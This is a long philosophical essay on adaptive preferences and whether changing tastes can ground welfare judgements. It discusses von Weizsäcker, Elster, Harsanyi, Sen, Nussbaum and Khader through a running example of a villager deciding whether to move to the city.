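Even if the city ranks higher, the villager may never find out. While she divides her time, she has to pay for a room in the city as well as the upkeep of her house, so the first steps may make her worse off whichever tastes we judge by. Von Weizsäcker uses the term "psychic provincialism" for people staying at a local optimum because they look for improvements near their present state, find none, and have no reason to think about very different lives.

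In his example, a person can afford a better basket, but the improvement path to it passes through baskets she cannot afford. She could follow the path by borrowing money and repaying the loan once she reached the better basket. An authority that knew her well enough might persuade her to do so, much as a doctor persuades a patient to live more healthily. Von Weizsäcker is cautious about this because she may not ask for the advice or may not take it, and if there are many local optima, the adviser may struggle to work out which way she should go.

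Von Weizsäcker thinks whole countries get stuck in the same way. People in Britain, Germany and Switzerland complain about their health care systems, but he believes large majorities in each would vote to keep their own rather than adopt either of the others. He conjectures that one of the three ranks higher than the others, and that a series of improvements could lead to it. But the first steps would cost more, and governments usually insist that health reforms reduce costs.

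The theory needs stronger assumptions when it applies to a whole society. An improvement path must then be an improvement for each person, and the Improvement Axiom requires everyone to prefer it to no change, even if their neighbours gain far more than they do. As von Weizsäcker points out, this amounts to assuming that people feel no envy.

### Whether accepted steps justify a refused end

The villager refuses to move to the city, then accepts ten steps that take her there. It is not obvious that her ten acceptances should count for more than her one refusal.

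Von Weizsäcker's test works better than later approval in the case of a drug that would make a woman love life in a prison cell. She would refuse the drug by her present tastes, so no improvement path begins with it. The test also requires her to agree at every stage, not just at the end, and there must be no improvement path in the other direction.

But in the illustration she agrees only because the steps are small. Her resistance is 1 if she makes the whole move at once, 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 in total if she makes it in ten steps, and 0.01 in total if she makes it in a hundred. Small enough steps can make her total resistance as small as one likes, and V reflects only what is left once it has vanished. That seems right if she resists the city because it is unfamiliar, just as a swimmer's reluctance to enter cold water is no objection to her getting in gradually.

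Judging by steps of improvement seems wrong if she refuses the move because she believes that people ought to work the land their parents worked. She may lose this belief in small steps, without anyone giving her a reason to doubt it. Parfit's young Russian would have refused outright to become a contented landlord, but he might still have become one by way of a better carriage, a larger house and more dinners with his neighbours. Those steps would not show that the landlord's life was better for him.

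A firmer principle might protect her. Suppose her resistance is proportional to the distance and comes to 0.6 for the whole move. Then each step of 0.1 brings a gain of 0.05 but meets a resistance of 0.06, so she refuses it. She would refuse smaller steps too, since the gain and the resistance shrink in proportion. With city tastes she would also refuse to leave the city, so no improvement path would connect the two places. Where she ended up would then depend entirely on where she began, and von Weizsäcker's theorem could not rank the village and the city.

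She may also judge the path differently if she can see all of it in advance. Suppose each of the ten steps lasts a year and she values all ten years by her village tastes. The first four years are worth 0.04, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.04 to her, and the fifth is worth nothing. The rest are worth −0.06, −0.14, −0.24, −0.36 and −0.5. The total is −1.1, whereas ten years in the village are worth 0, so by the tastes she has when she decides, she should refuse the path as a whole. If she could bind herself to stop, as Strotz suggested, she would take only two or three steps.

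The Improvement Axiom requires her to prefer the whole path anyway. It is a stronger assumption than von Weizsäcker suggests, because it can conflict with everything she wants at the start. The axiom is easiest to accept if she cannot foresee where the steps will lead, but her lack of foresight is a poor reason for following them.

### Vanberg's objections

Vanberg doubts the axiom for a different reason. The axiom seems plausible for someone who learns to enjoy playing the piano, but much less so for someone who takes up drinking or smoking. These habits fit the definition of adaptive tastes well, since smokers come to want cigarettes more.

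V does not distinguish between acquiring a taste and becoming addicted. If the fish in the rice and fish example were packets of cigarettes and all the numbers stayed the same, the woman would go from 6 packets a week to 12 when cigarettes became cheaper, and then to 16 as the habit grew, while her consumption of rice fell from 6 portions to 4. V would still rise from 4.90 to 6.00, because each purchase would be the one she liked best at the time.

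Excluding addiction on the grounds that it damages a person's judgement would mean that some standard other than her own acceptance of each step decides which improvement paths count. In his 2012 lecture, von Weizsäcker describes what follows a price change as learning, in which a person gradually discovers how best to choose from her new options. This would explain why we should trust her later choices, but it also turns the preference change into a preference update, which is an easier problem. Some changes of diet may be learning of this kind, but the smoker is not discovering that she always wanted 16 packets a week.

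Vanberg also finds a gap in the argument from the axiom to the ranking. Elsewhere in the theory, people choose between baskets at a given time, but in the Improvement Axiom they choose between whole sequences of baskets, which requires a new kind of preference. Even if someone prefers a sequence to staying where she is, it does not follow that the last basket is better than the first, because she may like the sequence for what happens in the middle. Vanberg suspects that von Weizsäcker relies on a further, unstated axiom that lets an economist judge the end of a preferred sequence to be better than its beginning, even if the person herself disagrees at the beginning. He also asks why an economist should want a ranking of single baskets if people can choose between sequences.

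This gap matters most when someone wants to skip the steps. Vanberg warns that a ranking of what is truly better can become an excuse for coercion. Here, a government might conclude from such a ranking that it should move the villager to the city at once.

I think the Improvement Axiom, read strictly, does not support the government. It compares an improvement path with standing still, and a forced move is not an improvement path, because the villager would reject it by the tastes she has when it happens. V also leaves out the years she would have to live through before her tastes adapted. At most, the ranking supports offering her small steps, such as a room to rent for a month or a job for the winter, and letting her stop when she likes.

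Von Weizsäcker does not always keep to this strict reading. In the 2012 lecture he says that a basket can be considered "superior" in a sense even if the person would reject an immediate jump to it. In the 2013 draft he praises entrepreneurs who introduce products that most people would have voted against but that customers later agree were an improvement. Here he relies on later approval of a change that people would first have refused, which is the standard his steps were supposed to replace. The entrepreneur is acceptable mainly because nobody has to buy the product, but this is an argument from freedom of choice, which, as Vanberg points out, does not depend on whether tastes are adaptive.

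Freedom to refuse each step may not be enough if someone else designs the steps. Von Weizsäcker worries about traders who lead people in circles and take a little money each time round. He is right that adaptive tastes protect people from this, but they don't protect a customer from a seller who leads them in one direction. In the illustration, a step of length d meets a resistance of d² and brings a gain of d/2, so the villager will accept any step shorter than one half. Anyone who wants the villager in the city, for whatever reason, can therefore get them there by dividing the journey into three equal stages.

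## Elster: how a preference was formed

Von Weizsäcker counts every step the villager accepts, whatever made her accept it. The social theorist Jon Elster thinks the cause matters. He argued this in a 1982 essay, *Sour grapes*, and reworked it the next year as a chapter of a book with the same title. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If we judge an arrangement only by how well it satisfies wants, keeping the grapes from this fox does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he was sure he could not have them.

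### From wants to their history

Utilitarians rank arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. Elster objects that people tend to want what they think they can get, so those who are offered little will often come to want little. Their contentment is then partly a result of the arrangement they live under, and using it to justify that arrangement would be circular. Elster concludes that satisfied wants cannot be the whole test of a just or good arrangement, and that we must also ask how people came to have their wants, or as he puts it, "ethics needs history". He compares this with Aristotle's view that we cannot always tell whether to blame someone by asking if she was free to act otherwise at the time, because she may have had a choice earlier.

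Elster considers counting people's past preferences alongside their present ones, much as Pettigrew later proposed. A record of what someone wanted at different times might show that her wants change to match her options. But Elster thinks this evidence is crude, since the same person may adapt at one time and not at another.

Elster develops the argument with a case close to the villager's. Farm labourers earn less than factory workers, but some stay on the land because they like being their own masters. On the usual view, moving such a labourer to the city makes him worse off. The economist Amartya Sen objected that an initially reluctant labourer may not always dislike the city, so the importance of the wage gap depends on how his tastes would change. Elster reads Sen as approving the move if the labourer would later prefer the city, which is the rule of judging by later tastes.

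Elster replies that we need to know why the labourer changed his mind. He may have learned what city life is like, or he may have grown used to it and resigned himself. To find out, we can imagine sending him back to the farm. If he learned something, he will still prefer the city, at least until he learns more, but if he merely adapted, his old preference will return. In that case, Sen's argument would support moving him in either direction, and Elster says we might as well not bother with preferences at all.

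The villager fails this test. A city dweller who settles in the village comes to prefer it by 7 to 3, so the villager's new taste for the city would reverse if she moved back. That taste therefore does not show that she has discovered which place is better.

### Telling adaptation from its neighbours

In Elster's account, adaptive preference formation happens without the person's awareness. Wanting many things one cannot have is hard to live with, and a drive to escape this tension changes what one wants. Several other processes have similar causes or effects, and Elster uses the following features to tell them apart.

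| Process | What sets it apart from adaptation | What Elster thinks of it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The new preference survives a return to the old situation | Social choice should rely on it |
| Character planning | The person reshapes her wants on purpose | It can raise welfare without loss of autonomy |
| Manipulation | Other people set out to change her wants | It is wrong on grounds of autonomy |
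| Addiction | The new want may survive a return, though she has learned nothing | It can enslave her |
| Precommitment | Her wants come first and she limits her options to suit them | It raises no difficulty |
| Wishful thinking | She misjudges her situation, not how good it is | Utilitarians may discount the frustration it causes |

Addiction can also be irreversible, so a lasting change isn't always a result of learning. The marks are easier to apply if we know something about how the preference changed. Elster imagines a man who doesn't get the promotion he wanted. If he decides that his superiors fear his ability, he has misjudged the situation. If he decides that the top job is not worth having, he has adapted his preferences. Or he may change how he lives to enjoy the leisure that a humbler job allows, which Elster calls character planning.

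Manipulation is harder to separate from adaptation when resignation suits the people in power. Elster quotes the political theorist Steven Lukes, who suggests that the supreme exercise of power is to make others want what you want them to want. Following the historian Paul Veyne, Elster answers that rulers can cause such resignation only if they are not trying to. Their subjects adapt because they could not bear constant frustration, not because adapting benefits the rulers. So a preference can still be suspect even if nobody planned it.

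Character planning, unlike adaptation, starts from a meta-preference: a person sees that she is frustrated, understands why, and decides to change what she wants. Elster thinks adaptation tends to lower a person's opinion of what she cannot have, often more than necessary, while character planning aims to raise her opinion of what she has. Suppose a woman who rates the city 9 and the village 4 must go back to the village for good. Adaptation may lower her rating of the city to 5, while character planning may raise her rating of the village to 8. Either way the gap shrinks to one point, but planning leaves her with a life she rates 8 instead of 4. Elster would not want her to close the remaining gap, because he thinks happiness requires wanting a little more than one has.

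Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, points out that ordinary utility theory cannot express this difference because it has no absolute zero. The woman who adapted has scores of 4 and 5. Adding 4 to each gives 8 and 9, the scores of the woman who planned, so the two sets of numbers represent the same preferences. To say that planning made her better off, Elster needs the comparability that Harsanyi tried to supply.

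### The Industrial Revolution

Historians disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution made people in Britain better or worse off between 1750 and 1850, and Elster tests his argument on this question. Historians look at wages, illness, mortality and employment. Elster adds that people's wants may also have changed, and may have grown faster than their means of satisfying them.

He imagines a pre-industrial society, the early industrial society that replaces it, and a possible later one in which people enjoy more of the benefits of industry. By pre-industrial tastes, the pre-industrial society is best. By industrial tastes, it is the worst and the later society is best. Elster also supposes that people had more satisfaction in total in the old society with their old tastes than they have in the early industrial society with their new ones. He gives no figures, but these would fit:

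| | Pre-industrial | Early industrial | Later industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pre-industrial tastes | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| By industrial tastes | 2 | 7 | 12 |

The welfare of people in the early industrial society has fallen from 10 to 7 because they now want a life they cannot yet have. But they would not go back, since the old life would now be worth only 2 to them.

A utilitarian who uses only rankings cannot recommend either society, because people prefer whichever society formed their tastes. A utilitarian with a common scale has to recommend the pre-industrial one, by 10 to 7. Elster finds this unacceptable, because people scored 10 partly by fitting their wants to narrow possibilities, and industry freed them from this. He insists that a large gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a small loss of satisfaction, and adds that we do not want to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers.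 He agrees with Friedrich Engels, who called pre-industrial life cosy but "not worthy of human beings".

For Elster, neither the earlier nor the later tastes settle the matter. People had adapted their earlier tastes to what they had, and workers might refuse to go back only because they have adapted to the factory as they once adapted to the farm. Elster is impressed that workers want more than they can get, which suggests that their wants no longer follow their options. He accepts that the pursuit of material goods can eventually become an addiction, but he does not think this happened in the early stages of industrialisation.

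For Elster, then, the 7 and the 9 are not enough to judge the villager's move. If she gives the village 7 because she never believed she could leave, he might favour the move even if city life brought her only 6 and a longing for things she couldn't afford. He has no such reason to favour it if she has always known she could leave and has never wanted to. We can say only "might" because he never says how much satisfaction a given gain in autonomy is worth.

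Elster admits a gap in the argument. The frustration of the early industrial period may have come from exaggerated hopes, and a utilitarian could refuse to count frustration that rests on false beliefs. A study of American soldiers found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more common, which the sociologist Robert Merton attributed to excessive hopes. Elster suggests instead that soldiers with poor prospects may have stopped wanting promotion, and that better prospects made soldiers want it again. He thinks that even someone who knows her chances are modest can become acutely dissatisfied, but he is not fully confident that this answers the utilitarian.

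### What utilitarians can reply

The political philosopher Brian Barry, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, found the case badly set up. Hardly anyone was alive in both 1750 and 1850, so it is unclear who is supposed to compare the two. Barry imagines asking a man in 1850 about Joe Higgins, who lived around 1750. The man might say that he would find Joe's life tough, but that it would probably have been all right if he had grown up as Joe. Barry thinks we should ask him whether Joe was happier than he is, a sensible question, but not one about rankings. This difficulty does not arise for the villager, because she could live both lives herself. Barry's point also does not undermine Elster's argument against utilitarians who do have a common scale.

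Against that argument, Barry says that Elster has not considered how utilitarians should count. Suppose a man in 1750 has three wants and satisfies all of them, while a woman in 1850 has ten and satisfies five. He is better off if we count unsatisfied wants, but she is better off if we count satisfied ones. A utilitarian who counts satisfied wants might welcome the Industrial Revolution without mentioning autonomy. But this doesn't defeat Elster, who needs only one possible case in which people gain autonomy and the total falls. Counting satisfied wants also makes the pebble-counting pill look better, since every new want that the villager acquires and satisfies adds to her total.

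Barry returned to the subject in a 1989 article, *Utilitarianism and Preference Change*, and the political theorist Robert Goodin published *Actual Preferences, Actual People* in the same journal two years later. A utilitarian can resist the pill by caring about how well people's lives go, judged by the wants they have, and not about satisfied wants as such. Creating a want merely to satisfy it would then do nobody any good. But this doesn't answer Elster's complaint about the fox, who really doesn't want the grapes, because the complaint is about how he stopped wanting them.

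### Autonomy as a remainder

Elster's verdict on the Industrial Revolution depends on autonomy, which he says he cannot define. In the book he calls autonomy a "mere residual", meaning whatever remains after excluding wants produced by a list of irrational processes. He does offer some tests for one of these processes, adaptation.

The first comes from a debate about freedom. Isaiah Berlin had objected that if freedom meant being able to do what one wants, we could make people free by conditioning them to want less. Elster agrees that conditioning does not make people free, but thinks we can call a person free if she has deliberately limited her own wants, as the Stoics advised. He adds that if a person wants to do something and knows she is free not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped her want. So if the villager knows she could take a bus to the city any morning, her love of the village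 is not a case of sour grapes, though it may have other dubious causes.

This test works less well for welfare, because a person can almost always decline a basket of goods, however few baskets she has to choose from. Elster therefore looks at how many options people have and how far their wants go beyond them. He also suggests, tentatively, that a change in someone's options should never reverse a strict preference. If P₁ is her strict preference with the first set of options and P₂ her strict preference with the second, there should be no x and y for which

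x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

Elster allows a person to become indifferent between things she used to rank, or to rank things she used to think equal, but not to reverse a ranking. A fox who preferred raspberries to strawberries should not reverse that preference because he has given up on grapes. In another of Elster's examples, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside the camp, he comes to prefer being a guard even to being free.

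Mongin noticed that these tests conflict in the case that matters most. Industrial workers want more than they can get, which suggests that they have become more autonomous. But they have also reversed their ranking of pre-industrial and industrial society, which the other test forbids. Elster could drop the ban on reversals. That would also allow people to reverse a ranking through learning, which he thinks we should welcome, as when someone who has always preferred fish tries steak and finds it better.

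Elster hopes that we can find out what autonomy is by removing the wants that undermine it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that this is not enough, because we must already have some idea of autonomy to tell which wants those are and what is wrong with them.

Colburn thinks Elster also needs a better basis for contrasting adaptation with character planning. Elster calls adaptation causal, but planning has causes too. He calls adaptation unconscious, but people get hungry and sleepy without deciding to, and this does not threaten their autonomy. He also says that drives shape adapted preferences while meta-preferences guide character planning, but people can adapt their meta-preferences too. In an example Colburn takes from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, a woman brought up to obey her husband hates washing the dishes and wishes she didn't hate it. It is far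 from clear that losing the hatred would make her more autonomous.

Colburn defines a person as autonomous if she decides for herself what is valuable and lives accordingly. Covert influence prevents her from deciding for herself. An influence is covert if it can explain her commitments only while it is hidden from her. Suppose a cinema flashes ice cream advertisements too briefly for the audience to notice, and people then want ice cream. They may believe they want it for its taste. If they discover what happened, they may reject the desire or find their own reasons for keeping it, but the flashes alone will no longer explain a preference they sincerely hold. Similarly, the fox cannot go on thinking that the grapes are sour once he realises that his only reason for thinking so is that they are out of reach. Character planning is never covert, because the person knows what she is trying to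 do.

Much that would count against the villager under Elster's test seems acceptable under Colburn's. If someone tells her that she likes the city only because she has lived there for ten years, she can agree and go on liking it. But if she had stayed in the village because she couldn't afford to move, and had told herself that city people were cold, she would be unlikely to keep that belief once she saw where it came from.

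Elster presents the absence of covert influence as necessary for autonomy and leaves open whether it is sufficient. It probably isn't, because a prisoner who knowingly trains himself to hope for nothing is under no covert influence, yet his contentment is poor evidence that prison is good for him.

### Adapted preferences worth keeping

Barry doubts that adaptation is irrational. Most people acquire a taste for what they can get and lose the taste for what they can't, and he sees no reason why they shouldn't. The British, for example, liked knick-knacks more and poaching less in 1850 than they had in 1750. If nobody planned this, Barry would call it "non-rational but fortunate". He thinks the fox is irrational because it deceives itself about the grapes, which most people who adapt don't do.

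The philosopher Donald Bruckner goes further and argues that many adapted preferences are fully rational and worth acting on. He distinguishes these from irrational ones by how the person appraises them. If the villager thinks about her love of the village, recognises that she would have loved another place had she grown up there, and still endorses that love, on this view she has good reason to stay. Bruckner admits it is hard to say what kind of reflection is required. Someone who reflects badly may endorse preferences that contradict each other, but requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding.

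Endorsement also doesn't help the woman who wishes she didn't hate doing the dishes, since she may sincerely endorse obedience. Colburn therefore requires both that a person would endorse her values on reflection and that her reflection would be independent. An adviser who followed him would ask the villager whether she stands by her love of the village and make sure she knew how hard it would be to leave.

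### Later approval and other people's plans

*Sour grapes* gives no general rule about paternalism, because its subject is what a theory of justice should count. But Elster's argument that contented people may have merely resigned themselves gives little support to a reformer who would change their wants and expect their gratitude afterwards. If people's tastes follow their situation, they will be grateful to him for moving them to the city, but they would be just as grateful to someone who moved them back.

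If people's preferences change because they have learned something, the new preferences deserve more weight than the old ones. But Elster specifies that these informed preferences are those of the people concerned, "not of some superior body". He suggests giving people chances to try new ways of living without committing themselves. One drawback is that people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would make better-informed choices but have less character. He condemns the deliberate manipulation of wants "out of hand".

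The reformer can still give people more options, for instance by building a road to the village. Elster does not say whether anyone may force people into a change that would free them from resignation. His verdict on the Industrial Revolution is about which society is better, and it does not follow that a government would have been entitled to drive people off the land.

A person may also limit her own options, a subject of Elster's earlier book, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Verbeek reports that Elster defines committing oneself as acting now so that one will later have only some of the alternatives one would otherwise have had. Being locked in by somebody else would shrink a person's options in the same way, but for Elster the difference is whether the want or the limit came first. Ulysses had himself tied up because he wanted to sail past the Sirens safely, whereas a prisoner may have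 stopped caring about travel because he is in a cell. Veyne makes a similar point about the subjects of ancient rulers, who glorified the men they had to obey. Elster comments that oppressed people may invent an ideology that justifies their oppression, but that this doesn't mean they invented the oppression.

A person who binds herself to a choice can still end up adapting to it. Elster observes that some couples marry so that they won't leave each other on a whim, while others stay unmarried to be sure they aren't together merely because they have adapted. No couple can have both safeguards. If the villager has her brother hold her savings until she returns from the city, she comes home because of what she wanted before she left. But if she is still content in the village at sixty, she may not be able to tell whether she would have changed her mind if she had held the money herself.

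Ulysses also needed a crew to keep him tied up. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, describes asking his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Real enforcers face the same question. In Michigan, gamblers can sign up to be banned from casinos. According to Prospect's *The nannyish state*, the first person to sign up was the first to be arrested for breaking the ban. He got a year's probation, and the state kept the $1,223 he had won. *Binding the Self* (2023) proposes that an earlier decision has authority over a later one only if it better expresses values that the person still has. On this view, the state may enforce the gambler's ban if he still wants to be rid of gambling. Parfit's Russian nobleman, who has lost his socialist ideals altogether, could release his wife from her promise.

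### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Elster and von Weizsäcker both say that people's preferences are adaptive, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions. Von Weizsäcker argues that people's resistance to change makes welfare judgements possible, because it prevents a series of improvements from leading back to where it started. Elster sees it as a reason to distrust the satisfaction on which such judgements rest.

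Von Weizsäcker and Elster can both be right, because they mean different things by "adaptive". Von Weizsäcker's term describes a pattern in which people do not turn against a change they wanted, whatever the reason, so it can cover tastes they have learned or deliberately cultivated. Elster defines adaptive preferences by their cause, and counts a taste as adaptive only if the person has unconsciously fitted it to what she believes she can have. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats this as one of several forms of adaptation recognised by writers on the capability approach, which judges lives by what people are able to do and be.

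Elster blurs the line between getting used to a situation and giving up on what is out of reach. His example of the opposite of adaptation is a person who prefers London when he lives in Paris and Paris when he lives in London. Mongin objects that this person can leave either city whenever he likes, so his tastes depend on where he is and not on what he can get, whereas the fox can't reach the grapes. If the villager is free to come and go, her tastes also depend on where she is, and von Weizsäcker's sense of "adaptation" fits her better than Elster's. If she can't afford to leave, Elster's doubts apply to her.

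Von Weizsäcker's theorem does not cover the fox, because it assumes that people always prefer more of every good, and a fox who would turn down free grapes does not. The same assumption means that a person who has grown used to less of everything, and doesn't complain, still counts as worse off in von Weizsäcker's ranking.

The two writers do agree about the danger of always wanting what one lacks. Elster illustrates it by adapting an example of von Weizsäcker's from 1971. A woman has two goods and will accept any trade that gives her more of the one she has less of. She begins with ½ of the first and 1½ of the second, and trades her way through

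(¾, ½), (¼, ¾), (⅜, ¼), …

Each trade looks like an improvement to her, but every two trades halve her holdings of both goods. Von Weizsäcker rules out such tastes so that his ranking can exist. Elster adds that a very conservative woman might refuse the same trades in reverse, because each would leave her with less of the good she has most of. Starting with ¼ unit of one good and ¾ of the other, she would turn down the first of two trades that would together double her holdings of both. Elster considers this akin to sour grapes, since she overvalues whatever she has in abundance.

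## Standards that do not move with tastes

If people's tastes follow their circumstances, one could judge their lives by a standard that stays the same when their tastes change. Harsanyi proposed using what a person would want if she knew the facts and reasoned well. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum ask what people are able to do and be. Others judge by the range of choices open to a person, whatever she comes to want.

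### What an informed person would want

Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy seems to leave no room for saying that a person wants something that is bad for her. In a 1977 essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he answers that such a claim makes sense only if her own preferences at some deeper level conflict with what she is trying to get. He therefore separates her manifest preferences from her true ones. Manifest preferences show in her behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Philosophers call preferences of this kind idealised. (Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal about what AI systems should aim at, uses a similar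 idea.)

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi adopts the term "informed preferences" for what a person would prefer if they knew the relevant facts. For example, Ron has pneumonia and prefers drug B because he wrongly believes it works better than drug A. If he knew the medical facts, he would prefer A, so A is better for him.

The villager's case could be like Ron's. Suppose she gives the city only 3 because she expects to be lonely there, when newcomers actually make friends quickly. If this mistake lowers her score for the city by 5 points, an informed villager would give it 8, against 7 for the village, and both sets of tastes would favour the city. But they agree only if the mistake lowers her score by more than 4 points. If it lowers it by 2, the informed villager gives the city 5 and prefers to stay, while the city dweller she could become, who knows just as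 much, prefers the city by 9 to 4.

Harsanyi's explanation of why people's informed preferences differ suggests that this will often happen. Correct information is the same for everyone, so he concludes that the differences must come from innate drives, life experience and social influences. The villager and her city self have the same innate drives, but ten years in the city would change her experience and the people around her. Harsanyi avoids a contradiction by counting only the informed preferences a person has at present. His standard therefore gives one answer on the day she leaves and another ten years later, like any rule that judges by present tastes.

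Harsanyi also discusses a case from the philosopher James Griffin, about a man who dislikes caviar but would love it once he had trained his palate. Griffin suggests that the man's informed desires would include a strong liking for caviar, although he can't enjoy it yet. Harsanyi replies that the informed man would like caviar with a trained palate and dislike it without one. In the same way, an informed villager can know that a year in the city is worth 9 with city tastes and 3 without them, but she can't work out from these facts whether to acquire city tastes.

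Outsiders may struggle even to work out what an informed villager would want. Harsanyi suggests that they infer it from her actual preferences, or from what knowledgeable people prefer. But the people who know most about city life usually live in cities and have city tastes. An adviser also has to rely on his own information, so two advisers with different beliefs will describe her informed preferences differently, and the villager, going by her own best information, will describe them as the preferences she already has.

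### Why satisfy wants she does not have?

Philosophers disagree about how to idealise a preference. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it survives what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly imagines the consequences of satisfying it and of not satisfying it. An addict's craving might survive this. Harsanyi asks why an addict who has concluded that he would be better off without the drug should defer to the result. Harsanyi relies instead on the person's own considered judgement, even if few others would share it. He cites Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he preferred pain to a clouded mind.

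Harsanyi sets aside some preferences as spurious, such as a neurotic's urge to keep washing his hands, or a taste affected because it is fashionable. He thinks that the more pointless a preference looks, the more likely it is to come from a psychological disturbance, and he includes Rawls's example of a man who spends all his time counting blades of grass. The same reasoning would set aside the love of counting pebbles that the pill gives the villager. But it relies on other people's opinion that counting pebbles is pointless, which preference autonomy was supposed to exclude.

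Regan (1985), in *On Preferences and Promises*, raises the more basic question of why it would be good for a person to satisfy preferences that she would have under other conditions but does not have. The answer is easy when the mistake is about means. Jones wants to go to Chicago only to see his friend Brown, but Brown has moved to Los Angeles, so the trip would give Jones nothing he wants. The question is harder when someone wants artistic achievement for its own sake, but only because of childhood misunderstandings about how to please her parents. If she would lose this ambition on learning where it came from, her true preferences do not include it. But she still has it, and she would be disappointed if others satisfied her true preferences instead.

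Regan points out that giving up the misguided ambition might not make her enjoy life more, because her new preferences could be harder to satisfy. Anyone who defends the change on the grounds that she would enjoy life more is also treating enjoyment as the real good, which Harsanyi rejects. Regan agrees that people should deliberate about what they want, but he doubts that anyone who takes satisfied preferences to be the fundamental good can explain why they should.

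A defender of Harsanyi could ask the informed villager what she would want for someone who still has the uninformed villager's tastes. Her advice would then be more useful to the actual villager. Similarly, a wine expert buying a present for a friend who likes sweet wine does not have to choose what she would drink herself. But the expert still has to decide whether to satisfy her friend's taste or educate it, and knowing about wine is not enough to decide that.

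### What people can do and be

In a passage that LibreTexts quotes, Sen says that someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter may still score high on happiness or satisfied desires if he has learned to want only what is realistic and to enjoy "small mercies". This can happen even when he understands his prospects, so better information would not necessarily revive the wants he has given up.

Sen and Williams argue that something can be valuable to a person who does not desire it. Under a severely oppressive regime, for example, people may lack the courage to desire freedom. Sen and Williams also reject the weaker view that the value of freedom need not be proportional to how much people want it, but that they must want it at least a little. They object that freedom could then be highly valuable to someone with a faint desire for it, and become worthless the moment the desire disappeared.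 An oppressive government could exploit this by suppressing the desire entirely.

Sen and Nussbaum therefore prefer the capability approach. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes bodily health, ties to other people, play and control over one's environment. According to LibreTexts, she calls preferences adaptive if people do not want something on the list because injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed what they want.

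Harsanyi and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon disagree about why a good belongs on such a list. Scanlon holds that people want friendship because they understand that it is good for them. Harsanyi thinks that friendship is good for people because they want it, and that it would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who could not enjoy company. But he agrees that people share much the same basic desires, including health, security, friendship and knowledge, so he and Scanlon would often recommend the same things.

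Harsanyi has another objection, which matters more for the villager's choice. He says that a theory of this kind does not tell us how to compare two different assortments of goods. Suppose the village scores 5 out of 10 for health, because the hospital is far away, and 8 for friendship, while the city scores 8 for health and 5 for friendship. If health has a weight of h and friendship has the rest, then

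village = 5h + 8(1 − h) = 8 − 3h,

city = 8h + 5(1 − h) = 5 + 3h.

The city is better if h is above one half. With village tastes the villager might put h at 1/4, which favours the village by 7.25 to 5.75. With city tastes she might put it at 3/4, which favours the city by the same margin, so her two selves still disagree about where to live even though both accept the same list.

Voorhoeve wants a public standard of welfare to weight goods, as far as is reasonable, by the relative importance each person gives them. Weights that the villager sets will change with her tastes, so someone else has to set them if they are to stay the same whatever she thinks.

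Nussbaum asks whether a person has enough of each capability, rather than combining them into a single total. This helps if the village has no doctor within reach, because the villager and her city self can both see that something important is missing. But the remedy may be a clinic in the village. If both places already provide enough of every capability, the choice between them is up to her.

### Asking before correcting

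A list of goods gives outsiders a way to criticise someone's preferences, and they may do it badly. The philosopher Serene Khader has tried to help people with adapted preferences without dismissing their judgement. Under her definition, which LibreTexts quotes, a preference is adapted if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that did not support such flourishing, and we think she would not have formed it in conditions that did. Khader keeps to basic flourishing because people from different cultures agree more about that than about the best way to live.

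The villager's love of quiet does her no harm, so it is not adaptive in this sense, even if she acquired it only because she could never leave. It might well be adaptive in Elster's sense. But suppose she also never sees a doctor, because no woman in her village ever has. Her reluctance may endanger her health, and she probably would not have formed it in a place where women were used to getting treatment.

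An aid worker who notices this should not yet conclude that the villager's preference is adaptive. Khader warns against three mistakes. The worker may look for a psychological explanation when the real obstacle is practical, such as the cost of the journey. He may overlook a trade-off, for instance if she is spending the money on her daughter's schooling. Or he may fail to recognise a good life in a culture or class he does not know.

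So Khader would have the worker first discuss with the women how the preference affects their lives. If he still has good reason to think they have adapted, he and the women look for a way to change things together. The worker may instead discover that the misunderstanding was his. Ina Conradie used similar discussions in a project with women in a South African township. The method offers less guidance if the women understand his concern, reject it and go on avoiding doctors.

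Adapted preferences still matter when we judge welfare by capabilities, because people have to decide which capabilities to use. Tania Burchardt studied data on people born in Britain in 1970 and found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education did so. If we count only the opportunity to stay, we treat leaving school as a free choice and may miss this effect. We could count whether they stayed instead, but that would ignore the judgement of those who had good reasons to leave.

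### From a standard to a reason to steer

Thoma (2020) describes an anti-paternalist ideal for measuring welfare, in which economists override a person's own views about what she wants only to serve other people's interests. Idealised preferences and lists of capabilities both make this ideal harder to meet, because a government can use either to argue that someone is choosing badly.

The economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend a mild response in *Nudge* (2008). As Otterholt explains in *The Taste Approach*, they cite research showing that people's choices depend on how the options are presented and on which option is the status quo. They want policy makers to use such findings to help people make better decisions about health and money. They call this libertarian paternalism because it aims to make people better off while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Hédoin notes that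 most economists who take this approach still measure welfare by preference satisfaction. But if choices vary with the presentation, a nudger needs to know which choices to trust, and informed preferences seem to offer an answer.

Suppose the villager's landlord writes to her every year about her lease. If the lease will continue unless she objects, she stays. If it will end unless she signs, she never gets round to signing and moves to the city. Her behaviour does not show which place she prefers. If she would prefer one of them whenever she thought about it carefully, the landlord could make that place the default. But if her present and later selves would disagree even after careful thought, he has to decide which of them to favour.

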